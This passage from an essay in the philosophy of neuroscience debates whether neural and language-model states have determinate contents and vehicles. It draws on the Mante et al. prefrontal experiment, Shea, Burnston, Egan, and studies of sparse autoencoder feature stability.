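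The point about consumers isn't very strong, because Shea can say that both readouts exist, that *p* has a content for each, and that researchers merely choose which one to talk about. The point about tasks is harder to answer, but Shea has a reply. He holds that selection is a causal process in which only some properties of an outcome are causes. A frog lives longer because it catches something nutritious, whatever colour the thing is. Similarly, ancestors that ran from smoke where there was no fire gained nothing by it, assuming that smoke alone was harmless. That is true whatever anyone's interests are, and it is a reason to describe the task as escaping fire.

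Shea concedes that some indeterminacy remains. Even given the frog's whole history, its cell could represent a fly in the biologist's sense or a nutritious flying object, and "fly" could cover more or fewer kinds of insect. He thinks we should expect this of a simple system. The cell may represent each of these things, or one thing that our words are too precise to capture. Either way, its content doesn't depend on who is asking. The units in the smoke circuit might likewise represent *fire*, *dangerous fire* or *something worth running from*, but running in response to birdsong with rain is a mistake on any of these readings.

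This defence works better for the indeterminacy within Shea's account than for his disagreement with Neander. An animal that runs from smoke without fire is right if the content is *smoke* and wrong if it is *fire*, so these aren't two imprecise descriptions of one content. The animal's history supports both functions, since selection favoured a mechanism that responded to smoke, and did so because running saved animals from fire. Shea says that the scientists on whom Neander relies are asking how a toad manages to track its prey, whereas he wants to explain its behaviour. If that is the reason for preferring one function to the other, then the choice between *smoke* and *fire* depends on what we want to explain, much as Egan says. A realist could answer that there are two kinds of content, each fixed by its own function, so that the animal is right in one sense and wrong in the other, and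 that scientists need to say which kind they mean.

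## One prefrontal experiment and three readings of it

Realists and deflationists have also argued over real recordings from monkeys whose neurons responded to both the motion and the colour of a picture. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied how a brain can act on one feature of a picture and ignore another. Their results have since supported three different accounts of what a population of mixed-selective neurons represents.

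### The task and the recordings

Two macaques, A and F, watched a patch of red and green dots for three quarters of a second. Some of the dots drifted together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and one colour outnumbered the other. On each trial, a mark on the screen indicated whether motion or colour mattered. In the motion context, the monkey earned a reward for looking at the target on the side the dots drifted towards. In the colour context, it earned one for looking at the target that matched the more common colour. Motion and colour each came in three strengths in either direction, giving 36 kinds of picture. Every kind appeared in both contexts, so the same picture could require opposite eye movements.

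Over more than 280,000 trials, the relevant feature strongly affected the monkeys' choices and the irrelevant one affected them only slightly. During the trials, the researchers recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal region that helps control eye movements, and the area around it. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined several neurons. Because they recorded most of these units on different days, they averaged each unit's response to each kind of trial and combined the averages. A "population state" in this experiment is therefore a composite that was never observed in one brain at one moment.

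Most units responded to a mix of the task's variables. A few responded to only one, but they didn't form a separate group. For each unit, the researchers calculated how much its firing changed with the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the context. The units' values for motion together define a direction in a space of population activity that has one axis for each unit. A direction like this is a *coding dimension*, because the population's position along it varies with the motion of the dots.

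While the dots were visible, population activity moved gradually along the choice dimension, in opposite directions depending on which target the monkey would look at. Motion and colour also pushed the activity sideways along their own dimensions, and stronger evidence pushed it further. Each feature had nearly as large an effect when it was irrelevant. Strong motion on a colour trial displaced the activity more than moderate motion did on a motion trial, even though that strong motion hardly affected the monkey's choice. The dimensions kept the same directions in both contexts, but the activity occupied a different region of the space in each.

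Mante and colleagues concluded that the brain doesn't filter out irrelevant motion before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. They also rejected two other proposals, in which context rotates either the motion dimension or the choice dimension so that the two line up only when motion is relevant.

The coding dimensions look tidier in the published plots than in the measurements, because the researchers reduced the activity to its 12 main patterns of variation and then made the four dimensions exactly perpendicular as part of the analysis. They found that the variables produce clearly different patterns of activity, though for colour this holds in only one animal. In monkey F, the pattern for colour closely resembled the pattern for choice, so the researchers could neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional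 dynamic encoding during decision-making*, add that the code for each kind of information has several dimensions, so a single dimension for motion is a simplification. They also report that a phase of steady accumulation gives way to one in which the activity rotates.

### How a network can ignore one of its inputs

Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network to see how a circuit could take in both features and act on only one. Every unit received the motion, colour and context inputs, and the units could influence one another. The researchers started with random connections and trained the network only to give the right output, +1 or −1, at the end of each trial. Its activity reproduced the main features of the recordings, except that the sideways pushes lasted as long as the inputs, whereas in the monkeys they faded earlier.

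When the motion and colour inputs are off, most patterns of activity in the trained network quickly die away, but those along a line, called a *line attractor*, persist. The network's position on this line stores the evidence so far. Each context has its own line, which ends in two stable points, one for each choice. A brief pulse of motion or colour pushes the network off the line. It then settles back, and where it lands depends on another direction in the space of activity patterns, the *selection vector*, which changes with the context.

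In an invented example, three coordinates give the network's position along the line and its displacement in the motion and colour directions. From (0, 0, 0), a motion pulse moves the network to (1, 1, 0) and a colour pulse moves it to (1, 0, 1). Multiplying each coordinate by the matching entry of the selection vector and adding the results gives a sum that stays constant while the network settles. The sum therefore equals the network's position when the network is back on the line.

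| Context | Selection vector | Pulse | Just after the pulse | Final position on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | (1, 1, −1) | Motion | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Motion | (1, 1, −1) | Colour | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Colour | (1, −1, 1) | Motion | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Colour | (1, −1, 1) | Colour | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |

At first, both pulses move the network equally far towards a choice. As the network settles, the movement from the relevant pulse doubles and the movement from the irrelevant one disappears.

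This is a good example of what Egan calls a theory proper. The function is a running total of whichever input the context selects, and the connections, lines and selection vectors compute it. In the monkey's surroundings, one input varies with the drift of the dots and the other with their colour. The artificial network's inputs were streams of random numbers with different averages, not dots, and it would select between them in the same way if they stood for wind and rainfall. A deflationist can therefore say that "this state represents motion" is a gloss.

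We don't yet know whether the monkeys' brains select in this way. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted the prefrontal responses equally well with two models, one in which the context changes the recurrent dynamics, as in the trained network, and one in which it subtly changes the inputs. This dispute is about mechanism, and further experiments could settle it.

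### Shea's two vehicles

Shea, who derives content from the correlations that explain success at a task, uses the experiment to show how a single vehicle can carry two kinds of information. He leaves out the gradual build-up of evidence and finds one vehicle for the context and another that varies in one way with colour and in another with motion. Together they produce a third state, which drives the eye movement.

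| Vehicle | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Context | Colour will be rewarded, or motion will be |
| Input, first dimension | Most of the dots are red, or most are green |
| Input, second dimension | The dots are moving mainly left, or mainly right |
| Output | An instruction to look left or to look right |

Shea considers other ways to describe the case. The states could represent earlier activity in the monkey's visual system, but this would explain how the monkey gets its juice only if we added facts about how that activity relates to the dots. One could treat the context and the input as a single vehicle, but that would hide how the monkey performs the task. The input vehicle could also represent colour only when colour matters, but Shea replies that this leaves out how the same property of the vehicle makes a difference in the other context.

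Two unrelated features can produce the output state, so it also correlates with a disjunction, *mostly red or mostly leftward*. Shea doesn't count this disjunction as part of the state's content, because other components track colour, motion and context more closely and the disjunction adds nothing to the explanation.

Some indeterminacy remains. The state that goes with red could represent that most of the dots are red, that red is denser in the middle of the screen, or that a moving surface there is mostly red. Shea accepts all three as equally good and thinks a theory of content should not single one out.

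The published analysis raises a different problem for *most of the dots are red*. The colour dimension in Mante and colleagues' plots separates dots by which target their colour favours, so if the red target changed sides, red dots would move the population the opposite way along this dimension. *The colour favours this target* therefore fits the plots better than Shea's content does. Unlike his three candidates, these two contents correspond to different correlations, so researchers could find out which correlation holds by sorting the trials by dot colour. Until they do, the dispute is about the theory proper.

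Egan's complaint about the frog, that Shea relies on theorists' preferences, applies here too, but Shea has a better answer this time, at least about the number of vehicles. In the trained network, the context input changes the selection vector, while the motion and colour inputs only supply the evidence to select from. Separating context from evidence therefore reflects a causal difference in the network, regardless of what theorists want to explain. This difference gives less support to his choice of contents.

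### Burnston's objection to separate parts and stages

Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, denies that Shea's division marks anything real in the monkey's brain. Burnston calls the rejected view *algorithmic homuncularism*. It holds that each content in an algorithm has its own part of the brain, and that each step of the algorithm corresponds to a causal interaction between those parts. Economists' models of choice suggest a brain of this kind, in which some cells represent the value of each option and pass it on to other cells that compare the values.

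The prefrontal population doesn't divide up like that, because most cells respond to several variables and no group of cells is the colour part or the context part. The researchers could separate the variables only by analysing the whole population. Burnston asks why we should count one input vehicle with two dimensions rather than two vehicles, or one vehicle with three dimensions, one of them context.

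Burnston also finds no separate stages. Every state of the population has a position on the motion, colour, context and choice dimensions at once, so there is never a time when the population carries the input contents but not yet the output. If Shea replies that his division gives the best explanation, Burnston grants only the weaker claim that parts of the activity correlate with contents in the algorithm. Shea could instead treat the whole region as performing one step of a larger algorithm. Burnston answers that this would leave much of the interesting work outside the algorithm, and that mixed selectivity is common in other regions too.

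The argument about parts succeeds against anyone who expects to find a patch of cells for each of Shea's vehicles, but Shea may not need one. He describes the input vehicle as varying along two dimensions, and a dimension of a population's activity can be physically real without having its own cells. Similarly, a car's northward and eastward speeds are different quantities, although no part of the car has only one of them.

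The argument about stages proves less than Burnston suggests. A parked car has a speed of zero, so having a speed doesn't mean that a car is moving. Likewise, a population can have a position on the choice dimension before any choice has begun to form. In the recordings, the population starts near the middle of that dimension and moves outwards as the evidence comes in. The stages overlap, so one cell doesn't pass a finished result to another, but the evidence still comes before the choice it produces.

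Another experiment that Burnston discusses fits the objection about stages better. Erin Rich and Jonathan Wallis trained monkeys to choose between pictures that predicted different rewards. While a monkey was choosing, the activity of its orbitofrontal cortex switched back and forth between patterns associated with the values of the two pictures. It switched more often when the values were close. If this is how the monkeys deliberated, the same population of neurons carried both values in turn until they chose, and comparing the values required no later stage.

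### Distinct effects as a test for distinct vehicles

Burnston keeps Shea's view that vehicles are real and proposes another way to count them. A neural system has distinct vehicles for several contents if two conditions hold:

1. Variation in each of the things represented has its own distinct effect on the system's dynamics.
2. Those distinct effects result in the system performing its task.

On this test, the vehicles for motion and colour can consist of the same neurons. The tone-and-flash circuit passes because the tone and the flash each control a separate response. In the smoke circuit, birdsong also has a distinct effect, since it raises *p* alone. But that effect doesn't help the animal escape from fires, so there is no vehicle for birdsong until a second readout uses that effect to find fruit.

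For the monkeys, meeting the test takes more than finding a coding dimension, because the population's position along some direction could vary with colour without that variation having any effect. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, reanalysed the same recordings with this difficulty in mind. They modelled the population's activity as generated by a small hidden circuit with eight nodes, two for the contexts, four for the stimuli and two for the choices. The nodes could excite or inhibit one another, and the circuit had to both fit the recordings and perform the task.

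The irrelevant feature was strongly suppressed in both monkeys along the directions that this model identified. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between the model's nodes, they got different directions from the same data, and the irrelevant feature was much less suppressed along them, as Mante and colleagues had found. The connected model accounted for only 11 per cent of the total variation in monkey A's responses and 7 per cent in monkey F's, and the unconnected one accounted for about 1 per cent or less.

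Trials on which the monkeys made mistakes offer some evidence about which directions matter. If suppression keeps the irrelevant feature from affecting the choice, it should be weaker when the monkey chooses wrongly. On trials where motion and colour favoured opposite choices, it was weaker in both animals and both contexts. Langdon and Engel couldn't test this by altering the monkeys' neural activity, but they could alter artificial networks trained on the task. When they weakened the connections that suppressed irrelevant colour, a network's choices became dependent on colour. In one network, a decoder found a direction along which irrelevant motion showed no noticeable suppression, but the signal there didn't drive the network's behaviour.

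Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, likewise found that as monkeys learned, their prefrontal activity changed towards a minimal strategy that suppresses irrelevant stimuli. So the prefrontal cortex may not always carry every feature in a form that can affect behaviour. On Burnston's test, the population has a vehicle for colour because colour guides choices on colour trials. Whether the trace of colour left on a motion trial belongs to that vehicle depends on which direction it lies along, which the original analysis didn't establish.

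Egan has little reason to resist the test. It concerns causal relations, so its results belong to the theory proper, and it supports her claim that vehicles are real even in a thoroughly mixed population. The experimenters also supply its list of contents. *Most of the dots are red* and *a moving surface is mostly red* vary together on every trial, so they have the same effects and the test can't distinguish them. Burnston calls the result a limited realism and allows that someone could combine it with pragmatism about the determinate contents we express in words. He still differs from Egan in thinking that the match between the population's activity and the task is enough for the population to represent something, before anybody adds a gloss.

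### The argument from content multiplicity

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, use the same experiment to argue that researchers help to determine what neural states represent. They start from the fact that neuroscientists increasingly treat populations, rather than single neurons, as the basic unit of representation. A population can track several features at once, each along its own dimension, as the sum and the difference do in the tone-and-flash circuit. They say that Mante and colleagues' plots show a single neural state representing both motion and colour, which they call *content multiplicity*.

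Their argument runs as follows:

1. Neuroscientists treat one and the same state of a population as a representation of motion and as a representation of colour.
2. Representation is exclusive. If a state represents motion, it represents only motion.
3. So a state can have both contents only if it has each one relative to something different, as a person might have one legal spouse in one country and another in a second country.
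4. Nature may supply suitable things for the contents to be relative to, such as two biological functions. But it supplies them together, and nothing in nature singles out one and leaves out the other.
5. Researchers can single one out, by attending to the motion dimension or to the colour dimension alone.
6. So the contents depend partly on what researchers attend to.

On this conclusion, researchers select among the dimensions and functions but don't invent them. The conclusion covers only the representations that neuroscientists posit, and Hacohen and Vishne leave open whether thoughts have content of their own. They do extend it to neural states with only one apparent content, because they think neuroscience should have a single notion of representation.

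The experiment supports the first premise less firmly than they suggest. The plots show averages compiled from separate sessions, and the colour signal was clear in only one monkey. Still, there is no reason to doubt that some populations carry information about two features at once, and the philosophical argument needs only one such case.

### Whether one content excludes another

Hacohen and Vishne defend the second premise by considering error. If a neuron represents red, it misrepresents when it fires with nothing red present. So saying that it represents red also settles how its firing relates to everything that isn't red, and they take this to be what makes a relation exclusive. They add that a state representing *red or leftward* doesn't thereby represent red, since it would be correct about a green thing moving left.

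Both observations are right. They show that the content *red* differs from the content *red or leftward*, and that each has its own conditions for error, but they don't show that a state can have only one content. Suppose a population state has the two contents *red* and *leftward*, and the dots are green and moving left. The state then misrepresents the colour and correctly represents the motion. This would be a contradiction only if the state had to be judged accurate or inaccurate as a whole. Hacohen and Vishne themselves say in a footnote that independent dimensions allow a population to misrepresent one feature while correctly representing others.

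Ordinary representations often work like this. A dot on a chart of children's heights can show a child's age by its horizontal position and height by its vertical position. Someone who enters the wrong height but the right age has made one mistake. Hacohen and Vishne could answer that the dot represents age only relative to the horizontal axis. But that kind of relativity is harmless, because people read both positions together, and the dot still represents height when someone looks at the age.

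Their own example is the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, which a viewer can't see as both at once. The comparison suits the prefrontal experiment in one respect, since the monkey acts on one feature at a time. But the cue on the screen and the monkey's own circuits determine which feature it acts on, not the researchers' attention. And in the tone-and-flash circuit the responses don't have to alternate, since the animal both turns its head and blinks when the tone and the flash come together.

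### Two vehicles or one compound content

Someone who accepts exclusivity can still resist the conclusion by counting vehicles differently. Perhaps the vehicle for motion is the population's position along the motion dimension, and the vehicle for colour is its position along the colour dimension. Each vehicle then has one content. Hacohen and Vishne hold that the vehicle must be the whole population because a coding dimension usually depends on many neurons. This shows that the two vehicles share their neurons, but they could still be distinct, as the car's two speeds are. By Burnston's test, there are two vehicles, provided that motion and colour have different effects that the task requires.

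It isn't necessary for the dimensions to be perpendicular. Suppose that motion of strength *m* raises the first of two units by *m*, and that colour of strength *k* raises both units by *k*. The activities are then

*n*₁ = *m* + *k*

*n*₂ = *k*

The two features push the population in directions 45 degrees apart. A readout can still recover the motion by subtracting *n*₂ from *n*₁, and the colour by reading *n*₂ alone. So this reply holds even though Mante and colleagues made their dimensions perpendicular afterwards. It fails only when the features push in the same direction, as colour and choice nearly did in monkey F.

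The example also shows that "the motion dimension" can mean two things. Motion changes the population's activity along the first unit's axis, but the readout that isolates motion uses a different direction, in which *n*₂ has a negative weight. Someone who identifies vehicles with dimensions has to say which they mean, and why the many directions in between don't also count. These doubts affect realism about vehicles generally, whatever one thinks of exclusivity.

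Alternatively, the population could be one vehicle with one compound content, such as *mostly red and moving left*. Hacohen and Vishne accept that contents can be conjunctions, so this satisfies exclusivity without any contribution from researchers. But on their view a representation of *red and leftward* isn't a representation of red, so neuroscientists who say that the population represents colour would be speaking loosely. They would mean that colour is one part of what it represents.

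This seems a minor drawback. The parts of a compound content can be right or wrong separately, as "five kilometres north and three kilometres east" can be wrong only in the second half. As long as the parts remain distinct, Shea's objection to lumping doesn't apply either, because one can still explain how the circuit uses the colour part on one trial and the motion part on the next. A single unstructured content would be worse, because a small error about colour would be indistinguishable from a mistake about everything.

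### Relative to a function or to an observer

The fourth step matters most for realists, because Hacohen and Vishne intend it to rule out every natural solution. They grant that evolution might give a state two functions, so that it represents one thing relative to the first and another relative to the second. But they object that "Mother Nature doesn't really do localizations". Both functions exist, and only a researcher considers one without the other. They say that tracing each function to a separate process of selection wouldn't help, because there would still be two processes.

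Hacohen and Vishne's own comparison with marriage suggests a reply. Suppose Alice is legally married to Bob in one country and to Carlos in another. She is married to both at the same time, regardless of which country anyone is thinking about. They point out that if the countries united and still allowed only one spouse, Alice could no longer be married to both. But two countries can exist at once without uniting. Similarly, a state can have two functions without those functions merging into one that would require the state to have a single content.

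Many relations are like this. A town can be upstream of one village and downstream of another. A geographer who studies only one of the villages may mention only one of these facts, but the geographer's interests don't make it true. A realist such as Shea can say the same about *p* in the smoke circuit, once it has separate readouts for fire and fruit.

Realists who answer this way give up the idea that a state has content purely in itself. If content is always relative to a use, "this state represents motion" is incomplete until someone says which use is meant. Hacohen and Vishne's argument works against anyone who thinks content is intrinsic in this sense. But teleosemantics already makes content depend on history and on the rest of the system, so its defenders have little reason to think content is intrinsic.

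The prefrontal experiment may not involve two functions. On Shea's account, the monkey has one relevant task, obtaining juice, and needs information about both motion and colour to do this across the two contexts. The different ways in which the population varies distinguish the two contents. Hacohen and Vishne also allow coding dimensions to distinguish contents, but a realist can use these dimensions just as well, by saying that the population represents motion along one and colour along the other.

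Content multiplicity therefore helps Egan's position less than Hacohen and Vishne suppose. They count her among the pragmatists they support, but her own argument is about rival descriptions of one correlation, such as *fly* and *food*, which imply different conditions for the state to be mistaken. Motion and colour aren't rivals, because the population can be right or wrong about each separately. Once the two are distinguished, Egan can still ask whether the colour dimension represents the dots, a surface or the middle of the screen. A realist who has explained how one population can represent two features still has to answer the same kind of question for each.

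## Whether the vehicles are more determinate than the contents

On Egan's account, researchers discover vehicles, but what the vehicles represent depends partly on the researchers' purposes. If what the vehicles are also depends partly on those purposes, the theory proper rests on the same sort of choice as the gloss, which threatens her combination of realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content.

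### What counts as the same pattern

Scientists have more reason to think something is real if they can find it again with other instruments, at other times and in other specimens. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace applies this standard, called *robustness*, to the vehicles that Egan, Shea and Burnston all take to be real. A pattern found in only one brain, with only one technique, might be an artefact of the technique. But to find a pattern again, researchers must know what would count as the same pattern.

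Researchers can genetically modify animals so that active neurons glow green. Suppose one group of neurons glows while an animal remembers a place, and a slightly different group glows the next day. Whether the vehicle is the same depends on what matters about it, which could be the arrangement of the neurons, the connections between them or the cells they send signals to. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because connections vary between brains and change from moment to moment. The same difficulty arises with single neurons. Two bursts of ten spikes have the same rate but may differ in timing, and neuroscientists disagree about when timing matters.

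In practice, neuroscientists *coarse-grain* their data, meaning they discard some of the variation. They smooth sequences of spikes, average over animals, or treat any active cluster in a certain region as the same cluster. Mace considers this good science but thinks it doesn't support realism about vehicles. Coarse-graining may lump together patterns that the brain uses differently, or it may remove the causally relevant property. The patterns that researchers identify as recurring could then be partly a product of the coarse-graining.

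Better instruments wouldn't solve the problem, since checking that an instrument detects real vehicles requires some other way to recognise them. Stimulating neurons and watching what the animal does doesn't help much either. If the animal freezes, something in the stimulated tissue has an effect, but the stimulation changed many things at once. Mace, in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, gives the example of memory traces. Some researchers look for them in molecules, others in synapses and others in groups of neurons, and current techniques can't alter one of these without changing the others. Even researchers who agree on groups of neurons can't say where a group ends.

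Egan's adding machine example provides a partial answer. Grouping the machine's voltages into types is also coarse-graining, but it has a basis in the device, which responds the same way to every voltage of one type. Similarly, "cat" and "CAT" are the same word to a reader but different strings to a program that checks passwords. The reader or the program determines which differences matter, and someone who studies them can be wrong about which ones do. A brain's vehicles could be just as determinate if later stages respond to some differences in activity and not to others. If two later stages respond to different features of the same activity, there are two correct ways to group it, one for each stage.

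Mace's argument therefore casts more doubt on whether anyone has found a particular vehicle than on whether vehicles exist. Mace describes the problem as one about our knowledge, and grants in reply to a reader that one could restate it "without too much loss" as a problem about identifying causal structure. Egan can accept that, but she can't then assume that the patterns neuroscientists currently report are the ones the brain uses.

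### Content as a guide to the vehicles

Mace and Roskies point out that experimenters find a vehicle by looking for neural activity that varies with what they take to be its content, such as a cue or a stimulus feature. The experimenters then revise their ideas about the vehicle, the content and the function together, and may decide that the timing of spikes matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a population rather than a cell. Mace and Roskies grant that a finished theory might describe some piece of the brain in purely causal terms, but they think it artificial to place content outside the theory when researchers rely on it at every step.

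Egan answered a similar objection by saying that theorists can use content to describe what they want to explain without the explanation being about content. This distinction is fair, since someone may ask why a calculator got a tax bill wrong and the answer may be a loose wire. But it concerns the question research starts with and the explanation it ends with, while Mace and Roskies are concerned with the stage in between, when researchers use a supposed content to decide which activity is the vehicle.

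Egan's direct reply to them is stronger. She agrees that researchers need an experimental variable, and she counts the relation between the variable and the vehicle as an essential part of the theory, but she denies that the variable is the content. She adds that a property can help someone discover a vehicle without being essential to it.

The frog example supports her view. Researchers who suppose that the frog's cell represents flies, food or small dark moving things will all find the same cell, because its firing correlates with all three. They can find it without determining which of the three it represents.

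Averaging causes more trouble for her. In the tone-and-flash circuit, the activity of *n*₁ is half the number of stimuli present. Suppose that tones and flashes each occur independently on a random half of the trials. A research team interested only in tones finds that *n*₁ averages 0.75 with a tone and 0.25 without, so it reports a noisy tone cell. A second team, interested only in flashes, gets the same averages for flashes and reports a noisy flash cell. Each team dismisses as noise the variation that the other reports as signal. The content each team assumed has therefore affected how it describes the vehicle, as well as how it searches for it.

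But both teams are wrong, and they can discover this. If they record responses to both stimuli, they will see that the "noise" isn't random, and if they trace the connections, they will see that the animal's responses depend on it. Causal facts can correct a description that a supposed content has distorted. For Egan, this answer is satisfactory wherever researchers can establish those facts, which is often difficult in living brains.

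A correlation can also suggest a vehicle where there isn't one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses at the time found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the pictures' emotional content. The paper describes a similar result for the language model BERT. Probes given the activity of any layer could tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews with accuracy well above chance. But probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies with random weights. The copies had learned nothing about reviews, so the probes must have been using information that was already in the words and survived the random processing. As with Othello-GPT, a probe's success doesn't show that the network itself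 uses the information.

### Rotating the axes of a known network

Researchers can read every weight of an artificial network and set any unit to any value, so if doubts about the vehicles remain even in a very small network, they aren't due to a lack of information about it.

Take two units that drive a head turn and a blink, with *X* for the tone and *Y* for the flash as before. In the first network, one unit's activity equals *X* and drives the head turn, while the other's equals *Y* and drives the blink. Both units are pure. The second network rotates this arrangement by about 37 degrees:

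*u*₁ = 0.8*X* − 0.6*Y*

*u*₂ = 0.6*X* + 0.8*Y*

Its readouts compute 0.8*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ for the head turn and −0.6*u*₁ + 0.8*u*₂ for the blink.

| Present | First network's units | Second network's units | Head turn, both networks | Blink, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Flash | 0, 1 | −0.6, 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0.2, 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

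Every unit in the second network is mixed, yet the two networks behave identically. The same trick works for any rotation. If *h* is the list of activities, *W* the readout weights and *R* the rotation, then

(*WR*⁻¹)(*Rh*) = *Wh*

so the new weights undo whatever the rotation did. There are infinitely many such networks, and only a few of them have pure units.

Alternatively, one can treat the two columns of activities as descriptions of a single network's activity along different axes. The axes that correspond to physical units are arguably special, because units can break. If the second unit sticks at zero, the first network loses its blink but keeps its head turn, whereas the same fault disturbs both responses in the second network. But an experimenter can remove just the blink from the second network too, by cancelling activity along the direction that flashes produce. The same changes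 are possible in both networks, but the networks differ in which changes a single broken unit can cause.

A nonlinearity can make the units matter more. Suppose each unit replaces negative values with zero before passing its activity on. This makes no difference to the first network. In the second, a flash alone now gives 0 and 0.8 instead of −0.6 and 0.8, so the animal makes 0.48 of a head turn and 0.64 of a blink. Rotation can now change the animal's behaviour, because the cut-off acts only along the units' axes.

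A nonlinearity has this effect only if it acts on each unit separately and bends somewhere within the range of values that the units reach. If the second network added 1 to every unit before the cut-off, and the readouts subtracted it again, no value would be negative and the rotation would again be harmless. Dividing all the activities by their combined length doesn't favour the units either, because a rotation leaves that length unchanged.

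Even when the cut-off favours the units, some choices remain. As Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, one can reorder the units, or double a unit's activity and halve its output weights. Neither change turns a pure unit into a mixed one.

Language models contain both kinds of case. Each unit in their feed-forward layers has its own nonlinearity, so it makes sense to ask whether one of these units is polysemantic. The *residual stream*, the main channel that carries activity past these layers, is closer to the linear case, because other parts of the model read from it and write to it through weight matrices. We therefore learn little about the model from whether a single coordinate of the residual stream is polysemantic. A nonlinearity can also favour units that still respond to several things. The unit *p* in the smoke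 circuit, for example, has the same cut-off and responds to birdsong as well as smoke.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, suggests that vehicles can include the distances between a model's activations, as well as units and directions, because the model's attention heads compare activations with one another. In a network with no operation that compares them, the distances would still exist, but the network wouldn't use them. So for Mallory, the network's operations determine which dimensions of its activity matter, just as the password program determines which differences between letters matter.

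### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

If several sets of axes describe the same activity, one way to choose is to prefer the set that needs the fewest entries at a time. A tone alone activates one unit in the first network and two in the second, so this rule favours the first. Sparse autoencoders apply the rule on a large scale. Their training reduces the error in reconstructing the model's activity, and either penalises using many entries or allows only a fixed number, *k*, for each input.

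If one dictionary were clearly the best, training a second autoencoder from a different random starting point, or *seed*, should find it again. Paulo and Belrose tested this using the same model and data each time. They compared features across the two dictionaries in two ways, by the directions that detect them and by the directions that write them back. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

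Two dictionaries trained from different random seeds shared 42 per cent of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features had appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a pragmatically useful way of dividing up the activity, not a list of the features the model really uses.

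Later work makes this instability look less severe in some respects. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing some of the stable features harmed the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

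Although the unstable features seldom reappeared individually across seeds, together they occupied much the same *subspace*, a region with fewer dimensions than the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often produce different axes within the same subspace. The same is true of the two small networks, whose axes differ although their activity fills the same plane. In such cases, one could reasonably say that the vehicle is a position in the subspace and that no single axis within it is privileged.

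The researcher's other choices have larger effects. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable across seeds when *k* was 64, about 56 per cent when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. The amount of data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples of a model's activity with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already nearly as good, but only 2 per cent of the features closely matched those of the full run, compared with 29 per cent with 50 million tokens. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity well using features that a longer run would mostly replace, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that it has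 found the model's vehicles.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Dictionary size raises a further problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, could describe a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, would need only "blue square". The rule of minimising active entries then selects the larger dictionary, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

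In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2. Larger dictionaries contained both new features and combinations of old ones. For instance, 657 of the features in a dictionary of 1,536 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. A second autoencoder, trained on the directions in a large dictionary, broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Such parts accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation among the directions, so the large dictionary's features were far from just sums of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

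A dictionary with entries for "blue", "square" and "blue square" could describe the same activity in two ways. Barez and colleagues note that this ambiguity arises when a dictionary's directions are too similar, which is probably unavoidable in current large language models. They describe recent work that retrains a language model together with its autoencoder to keep the directions perpendicular, which makes the features easier to recover uniquely. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries learned by ordinary autoencoders avoid the problem.

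The example also shows how much can depend on what counts as a match. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally, the direction for "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to each. With a threshold of 0.7, it would count as the same feature as both. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for another model, Gemma 2 2B. Mace's question about what counts as the same pattern therefore comes up even when researchers can measure everything. It matters less for Paulo and Belrose's results, because most of their pairs were either very similar or not at all similar, so a slightly different threshold would probably have given similar figures.

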